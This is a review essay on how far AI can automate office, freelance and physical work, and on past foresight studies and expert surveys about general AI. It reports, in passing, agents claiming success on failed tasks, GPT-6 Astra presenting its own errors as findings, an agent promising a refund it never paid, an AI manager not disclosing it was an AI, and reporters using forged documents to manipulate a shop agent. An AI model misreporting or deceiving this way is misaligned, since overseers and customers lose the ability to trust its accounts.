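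The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, but it started near zero. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, nearly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) both give 16.1%.) None of the three Fable 5 projects the Center displays would have satisfied a client. The ring, for example, looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

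Better equipment accounts for part of the rise. The newer agents could control a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours for each project. Because agents tended to overrate their own work, a second agent criticised it as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

The Center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It had roughly matched human judgements on earlier models, so the error appeared just as the work became good enough to look convincing. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. Noticing the mismatch required opening the 3D model in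 the right software, which AI judges don't do reliably.

Epoch AI's standard was the hardest to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that when their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

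For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who trusted the report would have learned something false, even if the rest of it was sound.

In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for an employee. The sample was very small, with only a handful of tasks from one research organisation, and the standard was set by staff whom the models could replace. But the staff's objections were specific, and most employers would share them.

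### Why the scores differ

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work explains more of this gap than a stricter pass mark does, because both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce by writing text or code. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index call for 3D models, video or audio, so the agent has to operate specialist software and judge the result by eye or ear.

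The freelance projects are also longer, but length seems to matter less than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people more time. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The pattern behind METR's time horizons, that models do worse on tasks that take people longer, therefore holds for software but not for this wider range of work. This means a 27-hour horizon on software tasks does not show when AI will manage a 27-hour architecture project.

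Instructions account for more of the difference. A GDPval task comes with the relevant files and a full description of what to produce. At Epoch, models had to find much of the context themselves, and they did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart with too much information. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even the freelance projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession, but they expect scores to rise along with practical usefulness.

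A score can depend heavily on whether a test gives credit for partly finished work. Epoch gives partial credit, so a model can score 65% without completing anything acceptably. In AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, an agent must carry out an office workflow across several applications, and a single wrong detail fails the task. A modest gain in reliability can therefore raise the score sharply, as it does on long chains of steps. This may explain much of the jump that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% for Astra.

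An agent that admits its failures is still useful, but many agents don't admit them. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an analysis in which GPT-5.4 reported success in 84% of the tasks it had failed, compared with 72% for a Claude Opus model and 91% for a Gemini model. A manager who can't tell the good work from the bad has to check all of it, which uses up much of the time saved.

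### Shops run by AI

In all these tests, someone else has already defined the task. An AI running a business has to decide for itself what to do, while feedback comes slowly and the people it deals with want different things.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from the company Andon Labs. In this trial, called Project Vend, Claudius chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and answered customers over Slack, while people filled the shelves. In about a month, the business's net worth fell from around $1,000 to under $800.

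Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and gave Anthropic's employees a discount even though they made up nearly all of its customers. It also said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

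Few of these mistakes came from a lack of knowledge. Claude could have explained in an exam why a shop shouldn't sell below cost. But customers kept asking for favours, and Claude, trained to be helpful, kept granting them. Tests rarely measure this weakness because answering exam questions doesn't involve bargaining.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Claudius ran on newer models, had a customer database and better information on costs, and opened branches in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

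Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which was much less useful. The executive cut discounts by about 80%, but approved customers' requests for lenient treatment roughly eight times as often as it refused them. It was the same kind of model as Claudius, so it had the same tendency to give in to customers. Both agents also favored signing a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

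More hostile customers could still ruin the business. *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, and reporters talked it into giving away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. They used forged board documents to overrule the AI chief executive. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. In February 2026, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in Andon Labs' simulation of a year in the vending business. It did this partly by promising a refund that it never paid, so good financial results can hide conduct that would damage a real business.

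In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease and made a Claude-based agent called Luna its manager. Luna chose the stock and hired human staff, but didn't always tell applicants at the outset that it was an AI. The shop lost money in its first weeks, as new shops usually do. This trial is much harder to learn from than a benchmark, because rent, location and curious visitors all affect the shop's profit, and nobody can repeat the trial a hundred times to separate the manager's skill from luck.

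### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton business school, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it a set of unrelated tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. By this limited definition, he calls Fable "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning a system that is general and often expert but falls well short of people on important parts of many tasks.

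In Mollick's most impressive case, he asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this existed. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the controls, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. This is better evidence that Fable can handle unfamiliar tasks than another exam result would be.

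He also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before cities put them out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students after a semester's work. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

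But Mollick stopped before launch because he worried that Fable would take customers' money without giving them equal value. Some of the systems the business needed also weren't in place. The trial therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but it didn't test whether Fable can run one, which is the stage where Project Vend incurred almost all its losses.

In another trial, Fable rebuilt a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a web page for each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When Fable explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it wrote confident readings without accounting for what Auden had said on the subject. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but found none of them itself. Epoch saw a similar pattern with its graphics.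 Mollick admits, though, that he may not have said clearly enough what he wanted.

One tester's cases can show what is possible but can't reliably show how often it happens. Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and he didn't compare them with human experts' work on the same tasks. He checked the literature site partly with other AI systems, which may miss the same errors Fable does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable is no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, so unusually ambitious tasks also show it at its best.

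### Robots in homes and factories

A general robot model turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Developers train it on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. It therefore generalized across homes, but only for a small range of chores, such as putting dishes in a sink.

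Its successor, π0.7, went a little further in April 2026. Researchers asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance that appeared in only two of the model's training recordings. In one, a different robot pushed a fryer shut, and in the other, a robot put a bottle inside a fryer. Early attempts succeeded 5% of the time, but the rate rose to 95% after the researchers spent about half an hour improving the instructions.

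The model could already make the necessary movements, since it needed no new training. But it couldn't reliably work out the right steps by itself, so a person had to supply them. The 95% figure comes from the company and covers one task after that coaching, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would do with the next unfamiliar appliance.

Broader tests give much lower scores. In the BEHAVIOR challenge of late 2025, competing systems attempted 50 household tasks in a simulated home, with partial credit for unfinished work. The winning entry scored 26%.

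Factory work requires more reliability but involves less variety. Figure kept a humanoid robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months, where it loaded more than 90,000 metal parts into a welding fixture. Each cycle took 84 seconds, or about 340 cycles in an eight-hour shift. A robot that succeeded 95% of the time would fail about 17 times per shift, and someone would have to deal with each failure. Figure aimed for better than 99%. Its robot did the same job in the same place all day, so the trial is poor evidence of what a robot could do in a factory it had never seen.

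So far, robots have become reliable mainly by practising a particular job. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence let a model learn from its own attempts at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes, which roughly halved its failures on the hardest tasks. The most widely used robots that work among the public also do a single job. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, gave about 14 million rides in 2025.

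Videos of household robots should be interpreted with particular care, because a person may be controlling the robot. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot NEO in October 2025, it said its staff could steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Chores done this way aren't evidence of what the AI can do.

AI is further behind in physical work than in computer work, mainly because it has less data to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable archive of grips, forces and joint movements. Someone usually has to steer a robot through a task to record it. Pooling recordings from different robots helps, as the Open X-Embodiment experiments showed, but the total is still tiny compared with the internet.

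Practice is slow for robots, too. A coding agent can attempt the same problem a thousand times in parallel and start afresh after each failure, but a robot has to repeat each attempt in real time, and anything it breaks has to be replaced. Simulation speeds up practice for walking, but it is less realistic for cloth, liquids and soft food. Robots also need hands and sensors that survive months of use, and better software can't make those parts more durable.

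### Cost, trust and slow adoption

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 broad signs of economic transformation and found no evidence of it in seven of them as of May. This is only weak evidence against AI's ability to do office work, because employers can have good reasons not to use a system that works.

Cost is one such reason. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks. Their test therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate, and concentrates on fields such as chip design and finance, where better work is worth a great deal. This selection is sensible for predicting sales but less useful for judging generality, because it omits the ordinary occupations that a general system should be able to handle.

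Trust and organisation slow adoption further. A law firm is responsible for a contract whoever drafted it, so a lawyer has to read the draft. A company may need to rewrite its procedures and give an agent access to its records before the agent can do anything useful. Claudius improved partly because Anthropic did this.

Field evidence can also overstate what AI does alone. Andon's staff stocked the shelves, Mollick told Fable which version was boring, and employees often correct an AI's mistakes without recording it. A business can report that it has automated a process even though its staff still do the most difficult tenth of the work.

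Hong and colleagues expect adoption to come in steps, as AI reaches an acceptable standard on one task after another. This has happened once at Epoch, where the researchers dropped a chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. When a model meets 95% of a job's requirements, someone still has to find and fix the rest, so meeting the last 5% may change employment more than all the earlier progress.

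## Foresight studies that judged general AI unlikely soon

Between 2016 and 2022, several expert panels and reviews predicted that AI would spread into more kinds of work but doubted that it would soon match human intelligence in general. Only one, a White House report, gave a clear date, doubting that this would happen by 2036. Many of their reasons have since weakened, some of them badly. The one that has held up best is that AI systems don't keep learning from experience as people do.

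### How foresight studies work

Governments and companies use foresight studies to prepare for futures they can't predict well. Analysts usually start by scanning research, news and investment figures for early signs of change. They then ask a panel of experts which developments matter most. Some studies end with the panel's judgement, while others also include scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the world might look in a given year.

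The UK Government Office for Science, known as GO-Science, has explained its method unusually clearly. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes work that it did in 2023 with over 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It worked quickly, to have the scenarios ready for an international summit on AI safety that November. The steps were as follows:

1. Staff and experts listed 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and also hard to predict.
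2. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
3. For each uncertainty, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI would still only respond to requests, with people overseeing it. At the high end was "Initial AGI", which could set its own goals and act without human input, even in the physical world.
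4. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Checking every outcome against the others for contradictions left 13.
5. The experts voted for the most varied and interesting combinations, and GO-Science developed five of them into full scenarios.

The checks for contradictions have a large effect on the result. If the experts decide that open access to AI and strong safety can't go together, that judgement removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could each go either way. Four such judgements can cut the 32 combinations to 13.

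GO-Science also deliberately left out any mostly pleasant future, because such a scenario does little to test a policy. It assumed that the UK government would take no new action before 2030, which it admitted was implausible. The five scenarios are therefore tests for policies, not a sample of likely futures. Two of them had the highest possible score for capability, but this does not mean the experts saw a 40% chance of AGI by 2030.

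### What the studies predicted, and by when

The White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was closer to a consultation than a full foresight study. The council held five public workshops and received 161 written responses. In the cover letter, two senior White House advisers on science and technology wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed people in "broadly-applicable intelligence" within 20 years, though they expected machines to overtake people at "more and more tasks".

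In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, quotes the main text of the White House report, where the council described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It defined general AI as matching a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks", a stricter standard than matching people at most of them.

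In the same year, Stanford's AI100 project published its first report, on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel expected useful applications in fields such as transport and health care, but thought that machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" were unlikely in the near future. This claim is about machines with their own goals, and a system could match people at most cognitive work without having such goals.

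Individual researchers made similar judgements. Boden (2017), a cognitive scientist, expected major developments in AI but called AGI a "pipe dream".

| Source | Judgement on general AI | End year |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | "Very unlikely" in the next 20 years | 2036 |
| AI100, 2016 | Machines with lasting goals of their own unlikely "in the near future" | None for this claim (the study covers the period to 2030) |
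| Boden, 2017 | "Certainly not in our foreseeable future" | None |
| AI100, 2021 | AI "very far from human abilities" in common sense | None |
| Shadbolt, 2022 | "Unlikely to be developed, or emerge, any time soon" | None |
| GO-Science, written in 2023 | "Many experts are sceptical about it arriving soon" | None for this claim (the scenarios end in 2030) |

GO-Science was reporting a disagreement, since it added that others, including some people who were building the leading models, were more optimistic.

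The White House forecast is now halfway through its 20 years. AI has become broad in that time, but it clearly does not match people across all cognitive work, and whether it matches them across most of it is still disputed. The forecast could therefore turn out to be correct, but "very unlikely" looks too confident because so much has changed in the first ten years and another ten remain.

### Task-specific successes

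In 2016 every major success in AI was narrow. The White House report noted that many decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little progress. The first AI100 panel pointed out that each application took years of specialised research. In 2022 Shadbolt still saw transferring ability from one task to another as the fundamental challenge.

The White House was right in 2016 that expanding narrow systems into general ones had not worked. This was probably the best reason for doubt at the time, but it is now the most out of date, since the same trained model can prove theorems and play video games. Developers built today's models by training them on very broad data from the start, and the failure to expand narrow systems was poor evidence of how well that would work.

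In 2021, the second AI100 panel called transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems" when they learn from unlabelled data. The panel was right about the technology but still expected general AI to take a long time.

### Common sense and contact with the world

AI100's 2021 panel thought the main thing AI lacked was common sense, which the panel divided into three parts: a vast store of mostly unconscious knowledge about the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to see abstract similarities between situations.

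AI systems have improved at all three, though not equally. GPT-5 earned nine out of ten points for general knowledge in the ten-domain test. Leading models now solve more than 95% of ARC-AGI-2's abstract grid puzzles. The evidence on understanding causes is more mixed. The best models can work out what each action does in an unfamiliar video game, but the best models in 2025 were barely better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible.

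The panel suggested that AI might have to be "more tightly coupled to the physical world" before it could have common sense or be generally intelligent. Shadbolt went further, calling AI's limited connection to the world the "single largest challenge to realizing AGI". But language models acquired much of their common sense from text and images, without a body. This is strong evidence against the view that a machine needs a body to do cognitive work. It has little bearing on physical work, where robots still struggle with unfamiliar chores.

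Shadbolt also objected that AI systems have no purposes or self-awareness of their own. That matters if AGI has to resemble a human mind, but most of the definitions that forecasters use concern only what a system can do.

### Planning, transfer and lasting learning

According to a UK government paper that accompanied the 2023 scenarios, AI agents would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction before they could do more than basic tasks without supervision. Reasoning and planning have since improved greatly, and agents now often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Self-correction has lagged, since agents still often report success on tasks they have failed.

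Many of the experts whom GO-Science consulted in 2023 also doubted that AGI would arrive without new model architectures (the basic designs of the networks). Developers have since made large gains without replacing the transformer. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the earlier scenarios, attributes the biggest recent improvements to training models, after pretraining, to reason before they answer. Those gains show that the existing design had much more room for improvement than many of those experts thought, though they don't prove that transformers can reach AGI.

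Shadbolt's worry about transfer included distribution shift, in which a system is given data unlike its training data. For example, a face-recognition system trained on one population may do badly on another. Broad training has reduced this problem, because fewer situations are unfamiliar, but hasn't removed it. Training in one field still improves performance in some fields much more than in others.

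Lasting learning has improved least. A network tends to forget old tasks when it learns a new one, an underlying difficulty that AI100 described in 2021. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, note that memory features are already widely used, while changing a model's parameters after its release is still a subject of research. Memory features are a useful workaround, though in at least one test a small model's own notes did not help it learn.

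### Data, computing power and energy

Some of the experts consulted in 2023 worried that developers would run short of data or computing power, or that making models larger would stop improving them. GO-Science reported that they didn't consider this an immediate concern, and so far they have been right.

The 2026 update shows the limits more clearly. The data used to train leading language models has grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate developers would need about 53 times as much after four years. Publicly available human writing may run out before 2030. Developers could turn to video, text from other models, or practice tasks that a computer can score, but GO-Science doesn't know whether these will be enough. Shortages are likely to be worst in specialised fields such as health care, where useful records are often private.

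GO-Science reports that the performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every ten months since 2020, and that clusters could be up to 20 times as powerful by 2028. The 20-fold figure looks too high, because at that rate clusters would be only about eight times as powerful at the end of 2028 as in June 2026.

A shortage of chips or electricity could also limit how widely people use AI without limiting what the best system can do. In one of the 2026 scenarios, AI can do most remote work but companies have to ration it because data centres can't keep up with demand. Expected power shortages are therefore a good reason to predict slow adoption, but a weaker reason to predict that AGI won't exist.

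### Earlier predictions that failed

AI researchers have long been too optimistic. The organisers of the field's founding workshop in 1956 conjectured that a machine could simulate every aspect of intelligence. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI's "grandiose objectives" remained largely unmet and recommended a near-total halt to research. Shadbolt recalls that when Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, people announced that AGI was imminent.

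This history of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AGI is about to arrive, but a poor reason to think it won't. The same argument would have sounded equally convincing every year until it failed. In 2019 it would have counted against a machine that could write a decent essay on almost any subject. A better argument would explain why past methods fell short and show that current methods have the same weakness, as the argument about lasting learning does.

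### The UK scenarios of 2026

GO-Science published its update in June 2026, working with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government's technology department. It made the effect on jobs a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six, and rewrote all the scenarios. The outside experts who reviewed or advised on the work included Shadbolt and Shane Legg.

The new scenarios follow three possible paths for AI's capability:

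| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compared with people in 2030 | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Length of tasks, in human time | Days, in fields such as software | A month or longer | Any length |
| Learning after release | Basic | Stored knowledge and fairly regular retraining | Continuous |
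| Robots | Repetitive jobs in controlled places | Some jobs in changing conditions | Complex jobs in many industries |
| Scenarios | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |

The middle column is the most important change from 2023. GO-Science's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, AGI arrives by 2030 if progress simply continues, whereas in the earlier set it was the extreme end of the scale. GO-Science doesn't draw attention to this change. Elsewhere it cites a stricter definition and advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold, because AI could transform society before reaching it.

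The low end of the range has risen too. In the 2023 report's least capable scenario for 2030, AI only responded to requests. In the update, even the slowest path has groups of agents that plan, delegate and check one another's work. The average capability score fell from 3.6 to 2.6 out of 5, but scores are relative to the AI of the time, so a 1 in the update describes much more capable systems than a 1 did before.

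In the 2023 version of the mass automation scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies replace workers with capable *narrow* systems. In its successor, "Transformation Economy", general systems can do most of a remote worker's tasks. GO-Science apparently found it natural in 2023 to imagine widespread automation without general AI, but no longer did by 2026.

Six months later, parts of the slow path are already out of date. On that path, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that take people days but is "limited at producing novel insights". Public models can now complete about half of METR's new 27-hour tasks, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The rest still describes current AI quite well, including its trouble with open-ended work and retaining new skills.

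GO-Science may also have underestimated how fast AI was progressing when it wrote the update. It cites a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI can do, but reports that the length of software tasks AI can do rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. GO-Science rightly warns that these figures come from software and don't measure messier kinds of work.

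### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, released its AI capability indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction and handling objects. Level 5 corresponds roughly to full human ability. In the original ratings, which covered AI as of late 2024, AI was at level 2 or 3 in every area.

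For the language scale, the OECD sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to test language ability, such as translation and answering questions, and matched them to levels. The OECD acknowledges that a type of test can move to another level when researchers make it harder. The ratings are also out of date because they predate nearly all of the progress in reasoning models, but they still give a useful profile of AI's strengths and weaknesses at the time.

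In early 2026, OECD staff used the indicators to describe four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. AI's abilities stay much the same as in early 2026 if progress stalls, and match or exceed people's in most or all areas if it accelerates. The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible. AI has improved so much during 2026 that even if progress stopped completely now, AI would remain well above the level in the stall scenario.

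The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has also published a set of scenarios, including one in which AI progress reaches a plateau. The Centre included it because a plateau could happen and governments should be ready for it, so the scenario is not evidence that the Centre expects one. Its *Beyond the AI Hype* concludes that transformative effects could come "within years rather than decades". Quoting the plateau scenario without this conclusion could make the Centre look sceptical about general AI.

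### Eight limitations and how they have changed

AISI instead asked experts what current systems still lacked. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues combined interviews with a research review and a workshop for AISI staff. They found that AI as of September 2025 lacked the general abilities needed to automate cognitive work on a large scale, and identified eight limitations to track.

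Most of the experts interviewed thought that continued scaling of language models could be enough to produce AGI. AISI deliberately chose experts with this view because it wanted to know what might prevent AGI in the fairly near future. Their list of obstacles is more convincing in one respect, since they had no wish to exaggerate, but it is also less complete. LeCun, for example, would presumably have added the lack of a proper world model.

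AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary from October 2025, groups the limitations under six headings:

| Limitation | In late 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Well behind mathematics and coding | Improving, but still behind |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People ahead on tasks longer than a few hours | Much improved in software |
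| Complex environments | Claude's office shop had failed to make a profit | Better in later trials, with more support |
| Reliability | Confident errors and invented facts | Still a serious problem |
| Adaptability | No natural way to learn on the job | Memory features help, but lasting learning is still missing |
| Original insight | Recycled ideas and uninteresting hypotheses | Much improved in mathematics, with less evidence elsewhere |

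AI has improved most at original insight. Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce new ideas of scientific value was a major shortcoming. AISI suggested watching for signs such as AI-written papers in leading journals. Within about a year, AI had settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which is better evidence than acceptance by any journal. Mathematics is unusual, though, because a computer can check a proof.

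AI's performance on long tasks has also improved faster than expected. AISI assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every seven months, and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2030. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a 27-hour time horizon would reach a working month in the second half of 2027. AISI also asked whether the trend would hold outside software, and there is still little evidence on this.

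Tasks that are hard to check may be less of a barrier than the experts feared. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, reinforcement learning is working well beyond strictly checkable tasks. Irving also argues that uneven abilities matter less once a system's weakest areas are at least as good as the best people. This is true by definition, but current systems are far from that level. For example, Epoch AI's staff would not have accepted GPT-6.2 Astra's work from an employee.

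Reliability is probably the most important remaining limitation for ordinary work. AISI was concerned that models often fail to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. An agent with this weakness may build many hours of further work on a mistake instead of asking for help. The weakness becomes more serious as agents get better at long tasks, because people give them more to do before checking their work.

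### "Not expected" and "plausible"

Nobody can score a scenario that has no probability, even though people often cite scenarios as forecasts. A person who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2036 would get a poor Brier score of 0.81 if it arrived and an excellent 0.01 if it didn't. GO-Science's scenarios can't be scored this way because it put their likelihood outside the scope of its work.

It would be hard to assign probabilities to the scenarios afterwards. GO-Science says the real future will contain elements of several scenarios and might move from one to another, so the probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. A set that runs from a slowdown to a take-off will also include something like almost any outcome, so the only real test is whether events stay within the range. The 2023 set was too cautious by that test, because AI had already moved beyond the low end of its capability scale by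 2026.

Forecasts that use phrases such as "any time soon" and "foreseeable future" can't be scored because they have no end date. The White House forecast of "very unlikely" in the next 20 years can be scored approximately if it used the phrase much as American intelligence agencies do, for probabilities of 5% to 20%. But a single forecast can't show whether the forecasters were good judges or just lucky. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts from which to measure anyone's accuracy.

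An event is "not expected" if its probability is below 50%, and "plausible" if it could reasonably happen, which might mean a probability of 5% or 95%. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 15% chance can therefore call it both unlikely and plausible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls AGI in the coming years plausible, which neither contradicts forecasters who think it won't happen nor supports those who think it will.

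Planners often need to know only that an outcome is plausible. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. The UK's health department has used the 2026 scenarios in a similar way. It took the three in which AI becomes most capable, left out the two in which progress slows, and treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption. This is sensible for finding weaknesses in the health system, but the department's plans are not evidence that advanced AI is coming.

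Sarma and colleagues propose making scenarios easier to test by deciding in advance what evidence would change a plan. They suggest that governments revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. People can check the first condition without agreeing on a probability or a definition of AGI, but the second is harder to check because the companies that build the systems hold most of the evidence.

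## Surveys, forecasting platforms and trend models

Unlike scenarios, surveys, forecasting platforms and statistical models give years and probabilities for advanced AI. Central estimates of when AI will at least match people in all areas range from about 2030 to 2116. The range is this wide partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. Most of the recent short-range forecasts whose dates have passed predicted slower progress than occurred.

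### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues have run the best-known surveys. For the first, in 2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They repeated the survey in 2022, and in 2023 they widened it to six conferences and journals and got 2,778 replies. The questions stayed nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

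Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

| Survey | Replies | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
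|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The researchers should therefore expect full automation of jobs no later than they expect such machines, but they put it about 70 years later.

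Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know why people gave later dates when asked about all occupations than when asked about tasks, but they point out some differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such a job will probably give a later date.

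Whatever the cause, changing the wording shifted the answer by more than most forecasters differ from each other, so neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much weight as a date. Changes between rounds are more informative because the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier, though the wider sample may explain some of the shift.

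Turning the replies into one date also takes some judgement. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance of success by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%, the average is 50%, even though one is nearly certain of success by then and another is nearly certain of the opposite.

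Forecast dates for AGI also depend heavily on whether the definition includes the last few tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of them, and gave a 50% chance of it reaching 90% within 25 years and a 50% chance of it reaching 99% within 50. The rise from 90% to 99% was therefore expected to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. Two forecasters with the same view of the technology could name dates decades apart if one defined AGI as doing "most" tasks and the other as doing "all" of them.

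Grace's group also ran a 2024 round. In July 2025 she wrote, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that the results "should be out soon", but they don't appear to be public. The latest published forecasts in this series are therefore from October 2023, before the first reasoning models.

### Doubt about a method and doubt about a date

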